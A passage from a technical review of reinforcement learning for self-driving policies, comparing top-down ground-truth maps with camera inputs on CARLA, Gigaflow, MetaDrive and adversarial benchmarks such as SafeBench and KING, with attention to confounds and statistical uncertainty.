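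Trumpp and colleagues trained their six-channel agent, RecurrDriveNet, on one million experiences, or about 28 hours of driving at ten decisions per second. The agent has a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and committed the 0.75 infractions per kilometre mentioned above. Agents that received the last few maps stacked together, without a memory, committed more than eight per kilometre, so memory made a greater difference than any of the map formats.

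RecurrDriveNet's task was also easier than full driving. A conventional controller steered the car, so the agent learned only throttle and brake. The agent also received a separate number indicating whether a nearby traffic light was red. It trained and drove in one CARLA town with single-lane roads, so the result is evidence of fast learning but not of robustness to new places.

The agent from Jaeger's group, CaRL, also learned steering and used far more data. In the group's scaling test, its driving score was 31 after 10 million samples and 64 after 300 million. The larger run also used mini-batches 16 times as large, so the improvement isn't due to the number of samples alone. That run took a week on a computer with eight GPUs, so learning from a map still required a lot of computation in this case. CaRL's wide, low-resolution map proved important for scores above 50, although it came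 with a lower score in the small test described earlier.

On the same benchmark, the retrained Roach scored 22. The group also retrained Think2Drive, another map-based agent, which scored 7. Think2Drive learns inside a *world model*, a neural network that imitates the simulator. The survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) had reported that Think2Drive reached expert level in CARLA after three days of training on one GPU, and Think2Drive's developers reported a driving score of 56.8 on routes they didn't specify. Jaeger and colleagues doubt that these were complete official routes. They calculated that an agent with Think2Drive's reported success rate of 84% per scenario would score about 0.6 on a route with 90 scenarios. Think2Drive's code isn't public, so errors in the reproduction may partly explain the score of 7.

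CaRL scored 64, only two points more than an imitation-learning agent that received object boxes. A hand-written program with access to extra facts about the scenarios scored 73. All these tests allowed training in the test towns, so the scores measure how well a policy can learn a known environment, not how much performance it loses in an unknown one.

Rowe and colleagues measured how much training a policy can need to learn from images. They trained a small image network in two ways, in a simulator with simple rendered camera views. The network passed a score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps when it copied a privileged teacher, which labelled the situations the network reached, than when it learned by reinforcement. Both versions used images, so the result doesn't compare maps with cameras, and the teacher itself had trained for 25 billion steps.

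### Cheaper simulation

A simulator that only has to supply a map doesn't need to render camera images. Jaeger and colleagues ran CARLA with its graphics switched off and collected 300 million samples in a week, or about 500 per second. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used Gigaflow, a simulator written for speed, to simulate and learn from 4.4 billion steps per hour, or 1.2 million per second, also on eight GPUs. The Gigaflow figure counts each road user's step separately, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

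Gigaflow trains by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Each agent receives structured data instead of an image. The data consist of points along the nearby lanes and road edges, the sizes, positions, headings and speeds of nearby road users, and the state of traffic lights. The simulator stretches, shears and flips its eight maps at random and gives agents different driving styles, a few of which include driving against the traffic. It also adds noise to what the agents observe. In a full training run, the agents drove 1.6 billion km in less than ten days.

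The resulting policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks without training on any of them. Two of these, nuPlan and Waymax, use layouts and traffic recorded on real roads. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed all of them to faults in the benchmark or the behaviour of other road users. This is probably the best evidence that broad practice that takes little compute produces robust driving. The one reservation from Jaeger's group was that the Waymax test took the policy's route from the human driver's recorded path, which can reveal the lane the human chose.

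Gigaflow's success doesn't show that the input was responsible, because the self-play, the varied driving styles and the amount of practice could each account for much of it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with a different simulator, PufferDrive, but the resulting policies didn't reach Gigaflow's performance. More practice can also compensate for less efficient learning. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, a version of CaRL scored 93.1 after training on one billion samples, and Gigaflow's policy scored 93.8 after one trillion.

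A simulator that takes little compute to run also covers only the variety its developers built into it. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps. If a simulator contains no fallen mattresses, a policy gets no practice with them, even after a trillion steps.

The computational advantage of maps and lists has shrunk, too. The simulator from Yin's group draws simple camera views, with coloured boxes for vehicles and lines for road markings, and drawing them takes only about 10% of the training time. Training slows as resolution rises. On 32 GPUs, it ran at about 1.3 million steps per second with images of 96 × 54 pixels, but at only 284,000 with 384 × 216. These images are quick to produce for much the same reason that maps are, because they leave out appearance, including textures and lighting. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their own simplified images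 can't represent weather, light or debris. Photorealistic images still take much more computation to produce.

### What a fair comparison would need

RecurrDriveNet, CaRL, the retrained Roach and Think2Drive, and Gigaflow's policy all lack a *camera arm*, a version trained the same way on camera images. Their results show that reinforcement learning can work well with structured input, but can't show that it works better than with cameras or that the top-down viewpoint is why it works well.

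To separate the effect of the viewpoint from the effect of privileged information, an experiment would have to hold four things equal. Both inputs must contain the same information, including the same visible objects, route directions, speed and memory of past frames. They must also cover the same area, so if the map extends behind the car, the camera agent needs a rear camera. Their *encoders*, the parts of the network that turn the input into features, must have the same capacity. Both agents must also have the same training budget, including the effort spent tuning their settings.

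Equal information is the hardest condition to meet, but a simulator makes it possible. It can work out which labelled surfaces the cameras would see, and how far away each one is. It can then draw those same surfaces either from the driver's position, with a distance stored for every pixel, or from above. Adding three more inputs would separate the other effects:

| Input | Viewpoint | Includes hidden objects? | Where the labels come from |
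|---|---|---|---|
| Full ground-truth map | Top-down | Yes | Simulator |
| Visible-only map | Top-down | No | Simulator |
| Labelled camera view with distances | Perspective | No | Simulator |
| Predicted map | Top-down | No | Perception network |
| Ordinary camera images | Perspective | No | None |

The difference in performance between the full map and the visible-only map shows how much an agent gains from seeing hidden objects. Comparing the visible-only map with the labelled camera view shows the effect of the viewpoint, and comparing it with the predicted map shows how much perception mistakes reduce performance. For a real car, the choice is between the predicted map and ordinary camera images, and the simulator's labels don't help with that choice.

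The researchers would also have to decide whether to give both agents the same number of training steps or the same computing time. Equal steps would show which input needs fewer samples. With equal computing time, the agent whose input is faster to simulate would train for more steps, so the result would also depend on simulation speed. Both versions are worth running, with several training runs for each input to average out chance.

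Yin and colleagues have come closest to this design. They trained agents on three inputs, using the same PPO recipe, nearly the same network and 50 billion steps. The first input was a full list of exact facts about road users and lanes. The second was a reduced list that left out other vehicles' speeds and the car's position and angle within its lane, which cameras don't measure directly. The third was four small rendered camera images. All three agents trained on CARLA's road maps, then drove without further training on layouts from Waymo's recordings of real roads, redrawn in the same simple style. The percentages below are shares of vehicle drives with at least one such event, in normal training traffic for CARLA and full recorded traffic for Waymo.

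| Result | Full lists | Reduced lists | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA: at-fault collision | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| CARLA: left the road | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| CARLA: ran a red light | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Waymo: at-fault collision | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Waymo: left the road | 6.7% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Waymo: reached the goal | 72% | 59% | 86% |

On familiar maps, policies given lists mostly did better than those given camera images, especially at traffic lights, which cover only a few pixels in the images. On the new layouts, the policies given camera images did better on every measure. The simulator computes these images from the same kind of exact data that the lists contain. By the data-processing inequality, the images can hold no more information than those data, yet they led to a policy that transferred better. Yin's group thinks the drawing style explains this. CARLA and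 Waymo roads look alike when the same program draws them, whereas raw numbers such as lane spacing follow different patterns in the two sources.

If that is right, a top-down image might share much of the cameras' advantage, since it would also be drawn in a consistent style. The experiment didn't include such an image, so it can't show whether this is true. The lists also included hidden road users and were limited to the 16 nearest, and the camera agent trained on 32 GPUs while the others used four. Because of the flat colours, the camera agent faced no change in appearance between training and testing, so the experiment didn't test the premise that most clearly favours maps.

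## Unfamiliar roads, traffic and weather

Delavari and colleagues write in their survey of CARLA research that top-down inputs make policy learning more robust in city traffic. Osiński and colleagues tested this directly in *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* and found no clear difference between map-based and camera-based agents, but they changed only the traffic. The studies below of new obstacles, roads and weather either tested a single input or compared models that also differed in other ways.

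### Lane changes and roundabouts from real traffic

The scenarios come from recordings of real drivers. The NGSIM dataset covers stretches of two American highways, and openDD covers seven German roundabouts filmed by drone. Osiński's group rebuilt all nine places in CARLA. In each scenario, the agent replaces one recorded driver and must make the same manoeuvre, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths.

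Each lane-change test starts five seconds before the recorded driver changed lanes. The agent succeeds if it stays within 30 cm of the target lane for at least a second, with its heading within 10° of the right direction. It fails if it crashes, leaves both lanes or takes more than ten seconds. In each roundabout test, the agent starts about 20 m before the entry and must take the same exit as the recorded driver. It fails if it crashes, strays more than 3 m from the recorded path or takes 1.5 times as long as the driver.

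All agents learned with PPO and the same reward, which was 1 for success and −1 for failure, plus 0.1 for each tenth of the manoeuvre. One group received a ground-truth map of 47 m × 38 m, another received images from the four cameras described earlier, and a third received images from a single front camera and a lidar scan flattened into an image. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the scenarios to training and kept the other 467 lane changes and 12,927 roundabout crossings for testing. They trained three agents with each input and tried some variations on the map. The table shows the average percentage of successful test scenarios, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

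| Input | Lane changes (NGSIM) | Roundabouts (openDD) |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 78.7 ± 2.9 | 86.2 ± 3.7 |
| Four cameras | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 88.6 ± 2.3 |
| Lidar and front camera | 77.6 ± 1.4 | 80.5 ± 10.6 |
| Map of the area in front only | 78.2 ± 3.5 | 82.4 ± 5.8 |
| Map without centre lines | 78.2 ± 1.6 | 83.3 ± 2.9 |
| Four maps from successive moments | 80.5 ± 2.2 | 76.2 ± 8.3 |

The map leads the four cameras by 1.7 points on lane changes, or 8 of the 467 test scenarios, while the cameras lead by 2.4 points on roundabouts. With three runs per input, the standard error of each difference is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. This gives 2.1 points for lane changes and 2.5 for roundabouts, so both gaps are smaller than their standard errors. Rough 95% intervals for the map's advantage are −4 to +8 points on lane changes and −9 to +5 on roundabouts, so either input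 could still have a moderate advantage. If runs typically vary by three points, a two-point gap would need about 18 runs per input to be twice its standard error.

The lidar agents were 5.7 points behind the map agents on roundabouts, but the lidar results varied so much between runs that a single bad run could explain the gap.

These figures don't support the conclusion by Osiński and colleagues that the map is "considerably better" than the other inputs. The cameras have the highest average on roundabouts, though elsewhere they are described as only slightly worse than the map. Using four successive maps raised the score on lane changes, although the researchers write that every variation on the map lowered its test results.

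The wording may come from an earlier set of runs. In a separate comparison of rewards, the researchers report success rates of 82.8% on lane changes and 91.4% on roundabouts for a map agent that seems to have the same set-up. Those scores would put the map ahead of the cameras by about six points on lane changes and three on roundabouts. The paper doesn't explain why the figures differ, and it gives no standard deviations for the higher ones.

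The same comparison suggests that the reward mattered more than the input. Without the small rewards for progress, the map agent's success rate fell to 74.1% on lane changes and 82.9% on roundabouts. With those rewards but without the penalty for failure, it fell to 70.7% and 75.7%. These drops of 8 to 16 points are several times the gap between the map and the four cameras.

### How unfamiliar the test traffic was

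The test scenarios were new to the agents but similar to the training ones. They took place on the same nine maps, in the same weather and with the same low-quality graphics. Some of the traffic was probably familiar too. Each of the 2,217 lane changes includes at least five seconds of traffic, which adds up to more than three hours, but the recordings last only 90 minutes, so many scenarios must overlap in time. Because the scenarios were split randomly between training and testing, an agent could meet nearly the same cars in a test as in training, while taking the place of a different driver.

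Appearance did not change, so the camera agents did not face the difficulty that most clearly favours maps. The inputs also differed in several ways. The map could show vehicles hidden from the cameras, but it ended less than 24 m from the car, while the cameras' view extended much farther. A tie may therefore mean that the advantages of each input cancelled out.

The recorded traffic also affects the results, because a replayed car never reacts to the agent. The researchers chose replay partly because the agent can always follow the original driver's path, so the manoeuvre is guaranteed to be possible. But their agents usually drove much faster than the original drivers, perhaps because the reward ignored comfort and most traffic rules. An agent that reaches a roundabout two seconds early may meet a car that would have braked for it in real life but drives straight into it in the replay.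 Better knowledge of the other cars' positions only partly helps to avoid such collisions.

Replay may also explain why the agents barely needed to see behind them on the highway. Cutting the map down to the area in front reduced the success rate by only half a point. The researchers noticed that agents with only a front view changed lanes as soon as there was space ahead. This usually worked because drivers on the highway kept a certain distance, although a few agents crashed into unseen vehicles behind them.

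### Successive maps and misleading cues

*Frame stacking* gives a policy past maps as well as the current one, and Roach uses it to judge speeds. With four stacked maps covering about 1.5 seconds, the success rate in this experiment rose by 1.8 points on lane changes but fell by 10 points on roundabouts. The fall is about 1.9 times its standard error, so it's suggestive but could still be due to chance.

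Osiński and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the agents learned details of the training scenarios that didn't help with new ones. A stacked input is four times as large, and the movements of several cars over 1.5 seconds could identify a particular recording. An agent could then memorize when a gap will open instead of learning to judge gaps. But if overfitting were the whole explanation, the problem should have been worse for lane changes, because the agents had only 1,750 of those to train on, compared with 51,752 roundabout crossings.

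Another possible explanation is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but is not a reason for it. Stacked maps reveal the car's recent speed, because the road shifts from one map to the next. On most approaches to a quiet roundabout, a car that has been moving steadily can safely continue. A policy may therefore learn to keep going because it was already moving, and give too little weight to a car about to cross its path. This would work in training but cause failures in heavier traffic.

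The stacked agents' behaviour is consistent with this. *Bird's-eye View Ablations*, a page of annotated videos from the project, describes one successful roundabout crossing as having "almost constant speed". In a failed crossing, described as a common case, the agent didn't wait as the recorded driver had, and another car then left it no gap. However, a few videos can't show what caused the behaviour, and an early arrival would have gone badly in the replayed traffic whatever the reason for it.

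A test for causal confusion would change only the suspected cue. For example, researchers could edit the past maps so that the car seems to have been slowing down, without changing the current map. If the policy then brakes at an empty roundabout, it is relying on the car's past speed.

Reinforcement learning gives some protection against relying on a misleading cue, because an agent that drives into an occupied roundabout loses reward. How much protection it gives depends on how often following the cue leads to the wrong action during training. Frame stacking isn't always harmful, since Roach, which stacks frames, learned to drive well enough for Zhang's group to use it as a teacher.

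### Unfamiliar obstacles and behaviour

*Fail2Drive*, the benchmark of paired routes, gives the clearest evidence that exact positions don't protect a policy from misleading cues. Its changed routes contain 17 new types of scenario in four categories. Some add irrelevant objects, such as a construction site in a neighbouring lane. Others require the car to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, slow down for one, or do something it rarely had to do in training, such as wait at a completely blocked road.

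Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, none of which is a reinforcement-learning agent. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of exact object positions from the simulator instead of an image, and the other six use sensors. The table gives the harmonic mean (2DS/(D + S)) of the driving score D and the percentage of successful routes S.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Drop |
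|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| SimLingo | One front camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| UniAD | Bird's-eye-view features from six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |

PlanT had the best score on familiar routes and the largest drop. It still did better than three of these four sensor-based models on the changed routes, and finished only 2.7 points behind TransFuser++. The models differ in design and training data, so their ranking can't show which input is more robust. But PlanT's drop shows that a policy can lose a quarter of its score even with perfect information about where things are.

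At one construction site, PlanT scored 100 with traffic cones beside the works and 0 when Gerstenecker's group removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. PlanT had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to the obstruction itself. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, although its lane was clear, because the mailbox was about where a cone would have been.

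Sensor-based models behaved similarly. TransFuser++'s result fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the warning sign from a construction site. SimLingo and PlanT both collided more often when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did, as if they had learned that only emergency vehicles break the rules.

A ground-truth map removes accidental cues in the weather and the colour of the road, but it still shows traffic cones. A reinforcement-learning agent could make the same mistake. If every group of cones in training stood beside a blocked lane, the agent would earn reward every time it changed lanes at the sight of cones.

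The four strongest models' scores fell by an average of 7.2% when they had to slow down for something unfamiliar, 33.6% when they had to steer around it, and 53.6% when the situation called for unusual behaviour. Irrelevant objects had little effect on most of these models.

When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT's score fell by 69.5%, compared with 26.7% for TransFuser++. Gerstenecker's group attributes PlanT's result to overfitting to the exact sizes and positions of objects in training. All four models scored 0 when a large wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, blocked the way. SimLingo planned a path into the photograph. PlanT doesn't receive images, so something other than the photograph must have caused its failure.

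A hand-written program with the same kind of privileged access lost only 1.7% of its score. This confirms that the changed routes are solvable and that the learned models struggled largely because of how they used their information. It doesn't show that the program can generalise, because the researchers had extended it to handle these scenarios.

### New road layouts

When Agarwal's map-based agents drove on new stretches of road, their success rate fell from 82% for goals 100 m away to 66% at 200 m and 41% at 300 m. If every 100 m were a separate trial with an 82% chance of success, 67% of runs would cover 200 m and 55% would cover 300 m. So the decline up to 200 m looks like ordinary errors adding up, but something else went wrong on the longest drives.

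The training method also mattered. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the map-compressing part of the network before the driving policy, the success rate rose to 90% at 100 m and 51% at 300 m. In the experiment by Yin's group, camera agents coped better with new layouts than agents given lists, but neither study compared a top-down image with cameras.

To test how agents handle unfamiliar roads, the MetaDrive simulator generates roads automatically, so an agent can train on one set and drive on another. According to *MetaDrive* (2021), the paper that introduced it, a policy can receive lidar, camera images, or facts such as the angle of the next bend and the speeds of nearby vehicles. Its graphics are not photorealistic, which lets it run quickly but makes it better suited to testing new road layouts than new lighting.

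Researchers using MetaDrive may choose an input for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each vehicle receives 240 lidar distances and the readings of 24 lane and roadside detectors. The researchers chose these inputs over top-down or camera images to save computation and storage.

Testing on new roads also requires checking that they are new. MetaDrive picks a scenario by dividing a number called the seed by the total number of scenarios and taking the remainder. The default total is 100, so seeds 37 and 1,037 both produce scenario 37. A researcher who trains on seeds 0 to 99 and tests on seeds above 1,000 is therefore testing on the training roads.

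*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which studies whether models that interpret images and text can make reinforcement learning safer, reports running into this problem. At first, about 40% of test drives ended in what the study counts as a catastrophe, both with and without such a model, so the researchers could easily have concluded that the model was useless. They then raised the total number of scenarios to 10,000, so that the test seeds led to unseen ones, and used only the corrected tests for their main results. A comparison between maps and cameras could go wrong in the same way, because an agent that has memorised a road doesn't need an input that helps it understand a new one.

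### New weather and a real car

Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* that CARLA's weather presets change only how the scene looks. Wet roads in these presets are no more slippery than dry ones, so rain can't affect a policy whose input is a ground-truth map. In the real world, a car takes longer to stop in the rain, whichever input its policy uses.

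Camera agents have to learn to ignore the weather. The usual approach is *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulator's appearance so much during training that the policy can't depend on any one version of it. Osiński and colleagues trained PPO agents with ten weather settings and two levels of graphics quality. They also added noise and blur to the images, varied the brightness, and blanked out patches. A comparison agent trained with one weather setting, low-quality graphics and no image changes learned more quickly and easily, but did worse than the others in a new town with new weather.

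They then moved the policies to a full-size car and recorded more than 400 test drives on nine routes totalling about 2.5 km. The policy received a 134 × 84 pixel image from a single front camera, and a separate network labelled each pixel as road, road marking or something else. The policy also received these labels, the car's speed and acceleration, and commands such as "turn left". It controlled only the steering, at speeds of 15 to 30 km/h. The team measured how much of each route the car covered without the safety driver taking over.

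The version trained with little randomization performed worst of the ten that the team tested on the road. This matches the simulator result and is good evidence that varied training images make camera policies more robust. In general, though, simulator scores predicted road performance poorly, and the two had little relationship among the policies that drove reasonably well.

One version received only the labels, without the colour image, and drove only slightly worse than the standard version. So a policy can follow a road from the driver's viewpoint with almost no detail of appearance. But all ten versions that Osiński's group tested received the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy would have driven with colour images alone. *Autonomous Driving in Reality with Reinforcement Learning and Image Translation* (2018) had already used labelled images to connect simulated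 and real roads.

The transfer was also incomplete. The team had trained its labelling network partly on real images from an area similar to the test routes, and had built simulated copies of about half the routes. Training included no moving traffic, so the safety driver sometimes had to take over around other vehicles and pedestrians.

CARLA's first two towns have only double lines on their roads, and policies trained there didn't respond to single lines in footage of real streets. A ground-truth map could draw both kinds of line the same way, but on a real car the perception network would still have to recognise single lines. The team solved the problem by adding CARLA maps with single lines to the training.

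In the other case, the car drove over a kerb on a bend. The reward encouraged the agent to follow straight lines between checkpoints, and on a simulated copy of that road the checkpoints were so far apart that one line crossed the kerb. The policy learned to drive over the kerb in simulation and did the same on the real street. A map would have shown the kerb's position more clearly, but the agent would still have earned reward for driving over it.

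Changing the viewpoint also can't remove differences between how the simulated and real cars respond. The team matched the simulator's maximum steering angle and steering delay to the real car's. It also trained two agents with random variations in speed, steering and delay, but both drove poorly on the road. The agent with a memory did slightly worse, although in theory it could have used its first few seconds of driving to work out how the car was responding.

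The team suggested a bird's-eye view as a possible next step. Several of its members then tested one in *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios*, but only in the simulator and with ground-truth maps. Those tests did not establish whether a policy would drive a real car better with a map that a network predicted.

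## Adversarial traffic

Testers create adversarial scenarios because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) puts the rate at about one in every 30,000 miles, citing test records from California. It also compares agents that used ground-truth maps with agents that used camera images. The map helped a lot with one learning algorithm and hardly at all with another, although it ought to be an advantage in adversarial traffic, where the danger comes from the positions of other road users, which the map shows exactly.

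### How a program finds a crash

In the example of the child behind the van on a residential street, a scenario generator can adjust a few numbers that describe the scene, such as when the child starts to run and how fast. It runs the drive in a simulator, measures how close the car came to a collision, changes the numbers and runs the drive again.

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, give a typical version of this measure. Their search adjusts the movements of other cars to make the following cost as small as possible:

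C = φ_ego + λφ_cars + γφ_road.

The first term is the average distance between the tested car and the adversarial car that stays closest to it. The second rises when two adversarial cars come too close to each other, and the third rises when one of them nears the edge of the road. Without these last two terms, which are weighted by λ and γ, the search could cause a crash by sending a car across the pavement. Each adversarial car has a steering value and an acceleration value at each of the 80 steps in a 20-second drive, so a search with four cars adjusts 4 × 80 × 2 = 640 numbers.

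Many generators use *black-box* search, which tries different scenario parameters and looks only at the results. KING instead uses derivatives to work out which way to change each parameter. CARLA can't supply these derivatives, so KING calculates them from a *bicycle model*, a simple formula for how a vehicle moves when it steers and accelerates. With three minutes of computing time per route, KING made a map-based policy crash in 82.5% of 240 scenarios. The best black-box method caused crashes in 68.3% and random search in 66.7%, so this policy was easy to crash even without a clever search.

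A crash is weak evidence against a policy if no driver could have avoided it. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore tested a hand-written program with privileged information on the same scenarios. It found no safe way through about 20% of them.

### SafeBench's scenarios and agents

SafeBench runs in CARLA and has eight types of scenario, taken from the US road-safety agency's list of common pre-crash situations. In two of them, a pedestrian or cyclist appears unexpectedly, while the car is turning or on a straight road, where something usually blocks the view. In another two, the car has to change lanes to pass a slow vehicle, or use the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction. The other four take place at junctions, where another vehicle runs a red light, comes towards the car as it turns left, crosses in front of it as it turns right, or meets it where there are no signals.

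Xu and colleagues prepared ten routes for each type and used four generators to create variations. For generators that needed a policy to attack, they trained a separate SAC agent. The table shows how often each generator's scenarios made that agent crash, before the researchers chose which ones to keep.

| Generator | How it creates scenarios | Crashes | Scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | Learns by trial and error where other road users should start | 48.9% | 481 of 800 |
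| AdvSim | Alters vehicles' paths by black-box search | 62.0% | 585 of 800 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | Tries a grid of settings within hand-written rules | 67.0% | 629 of 740 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Searches for paths that obey explicit constraints | 73.4% | 657 of 800 |

To select scenarios, the researchers ran all 3,140 candidates with four agents that received four numbers as input instead of images. They kept the 2,352 in which at least two of these agents crashed. They don't describe checking whether a better driver could have avoided the crashes. Each scenario type also has a benign version, in which CARLA's autopilot drives the other vehicles and everything else is the same.

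All the tested agents trained on benign traffic in a single CARLA town, so none had faced an attack before. The simplest input is four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's forward speed, its turning speed, and a signal that indicates a vehicle ahead. A second adds seven numbers for directions, including the next turn. A third adds a ground-truth map of the car's surroundings, with boxes for vehicles and lines for the lanes and route. The fourth adds an image from a front camera to the original four numbers.

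The comparison between map and camera is fairer than most because both agents get the same four numbers and the same reward, and the paper describes one image encoder design for both. However, that reward may have been poorly suited to hostile traffic. According to the paper's appendix, an agent lost 1 for a collision but 10 for speeding.

### How the map and camera agents performed

The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines ten measures. Collisions make up about half of it, and running red lights, running stop signs and driving off the road make up about 30%. The rest covers progress, route following and comfort. PPO and SAC are the only algorithms that Xu and colleagues tested with all four inputs. In the table, the collision rate and the average time to finish a route come from the safety-critical scenarios.

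| Algorithm and input | Benign score | Safety-critical score | Drop | Collision rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, map | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.037 (5%) | 41.6% | 30.7 s |
| PPO, camera | 0.613 | 0.589 | 0.024 (4%) | 60.0% | 31.9 s |
| PPO, four numbers | 0.819 | 0.622 | 0.197 (24%) | 60.3% | 18.0 s |
| PPO, numbers and directions | 0.628 | 0.518 | 0.110 (18%) | 73.9% | 21.3 s |
| SAC, map | 0.840 | 0.506 | 0.334 (40%) | 78.2% | 17.9 s |
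| SAC, camera | 0.812 | 0.504 | 0.308 (38%) | 82.9% | 15.5 s |
| SAC, four numbers | 0.833 | 0.497 | 0.336 (40%) | 82.9% | 16.8 s |
| SAC, numbers and directions | 0.752 | 0.569 | 0.183 (24%) | 67.6% | 23.4 s |

With PPO, the map agent scored 0.105 higher than the camera agent in safety-critical traffic and crashed far less often. With SAC, it scored only 0.002 higher. Changing the algorithm generally made more difference than changing the input. PPO scored 0.188 higher than SAC with the map and 0.085 higher with the camera. However, SAC did better than PPO when the agents received directions.

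SAC crashed more often with the map (78.2% of drives) than with the direction numbers (67.6%), even though the map showed the route and the surrounding vehicles.

The PPO agent with the map also scored 0.118 higher than the one with the camera in benign traffic, and its lead was slightly smaller in hostile traffic. So the map seems to have helped PPO learn to drive, but these scores don't show that it gave any extra protection against attacks. The camera agent drove an average of 15.1 m off the road in each safety-critical test, compared with 2.2 m for the map agent, which suggests that the camera agent had trouble with basic driving.

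The camera agents were slightly more robust than the map agents with both algorithms, as measured by the drop in score from benign traffic. But the PPO camera agent had the lowest benign score in the table, so its score had little room to fall. The ranking is different for each agent's worst scenario type, where PPO averaged 0.393 with the map, 0.407 with the camera and 0.426 with the four numbers, although these differences are small.

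The scores for each scenario type show where the map helped:

| Scenario type | PPO, map | PPO, camera | SAC, map | SAC, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a straight road | 0.818 | 0.542 | 0.501 | 0.634 |
| Obstacle while turning | 0.632 | 0.503 | 0.567 | 0.570 |
| Lane change | 0.555 | 0.407 | 0.647 | 0.436 |
| Passing in the oncoming lane | 0.393 | 0.425 | 0.446 | 0.427 |
| Other vehicle runs a red light | 0.918 | 0.928 | 0.486 | 0.481 |
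| Left turn across traffic | 0.664 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Right turn | 0.729 | 0.579 | 0.449 | 0.527 |
| Junction without signals | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.434 | 0.425 |

Under SAC, the two agents nearly tied overall because large differences between scenarios cancelled out. The map agent was 0.211 better at changing lanes, while the camera agent was 0.133 better when a pedestrian or cyclist appeared on a straight road. The camera agent's lead is surprising because this scenario most resembles the child behind the van, and knowing about hidden road users should help most there. Under PPO, the map agent did have its largest lead in this scenario. However, the paper's description of the map mentions boxes only for vehicles, so it's unclear whether the map showed pedestrians.

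### Other explanations for the results

The map covers the car's surroundings, while the single camera faces forwards and so gives its agent a narrower view, but this seems to have made little difference when another vehicle crossed the car's path at a junction. When the other vehicle ran a red light, results for the two inputs were within 0.01 of each other under both algorithms. The map also shows the route, while the camera agent gets only the distance to the next point on it. The PPO camera agent often left the road, possibly because it lacked this route information, although the SAC camera agent had the same input and followed its route more closely than any other agent.

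Some of the difference between the algorithms may come from how the researchers generated the scenarios. The generators that needed a target attacked an SAC agent, and a scenario timed to make one agent crash may fail against an agent that drives differently. Hanselmann and colleagues saw this effect when they trained their map-based policy further on ordinary traffic alone, and its collision rate in a held-out set of attacks fell from 100% to 57%. The adversarial cars followed fixed paths, so a policy could avoid some of them just by driving a little differently.

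In SafeBench, the PPO agents with images took almost twice as long to finish a route as the SAC agents with the same inputs, so they may have arrived too late for some of the traps. Speed can't explain all the differences in collisions, because when both agents used the four numbers, PPO was only about a second slower than SAC and its collision rate was still 22.6 percentage points lower. It also can't explain why the PPO map agent beat the PPO camera agent, since they took about the same time. But it may partly explain why the map agent crashed less than the PPO agent with four numbers, which was much faster.

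The selection rule puts the four-number agents at a disadvantage, because the final test consists of scenarios in which at least two of them had already failed. Comparing them with the map agents therefore exaggerates the benefit of adding a map. The rule distorts the comparison between map and camera agents less, because neither kind was used to select the scenarios. It could still favour the map if the chosen scenarios often involved dangers outside the camera's view.

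Xu and colleagues report a single figure for each agent and mark error bars as not applicable. If the 2,352 drives were independent, the 18.4-point difference in collision rates between PPO's map and camera agents would have a 95% margin of about 3 points. The drives are variations on only 80 routes, so the real margin is wider. The 3-point estimate also leaves out differences between training runs, which were large for Roach. The map's lead of 0.002 under SAC is too small to be meaningful, and even the larger lead under PPO needs to be confirmed with repeated training runs.

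The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. According to the text, PPO's route completion with the map was 10.1% below SAC's, but the table lists 0.756 for PPO and 0.674 for SAC. The researchers probably meant route following, where PPO scored 0.782 and SAC 0.883, a difference of 0.101. Another table lists a score of 0.050 for the PPO camera agent's progress and route following, but the score calculated from its component measures is about 0.59. The text also states that agents with the map had the lowest collision rates, which is true for PPO but not for SAC.

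The PPO map agent has an overall score of 0.694 in one table and 0.679 in another. The difference is probably due to averaging, not an error. The 0.694 is a simple average over the eight scenario types, while the 0.679 seems to give more weight to types with more scenarios.

### Attacks on a map-based and a sensor-based policy

*KING* also tests a policy that uses a ground-truth map and one that uses sensors, but both learned by imitation. AIM-BEV, the map-based policy, receives a map with separate channels for the road, the lanes and other road users. The map shows only the present moment, so it doesn't reveal speeds. TransFuser, the sensor-based policy, combines a front camera image with a lidar grid.

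Hanselmann and colleagues first tested both policies on 82 short routes through busy junctions with hand-written scenarios. Each policy collided on 17.5% of the routes, compared with 3.7% for the hand-written program with privileged information. The map-based policy had the higher driving score (86.7 vs. 80.0) because it committed fewer offences overall.

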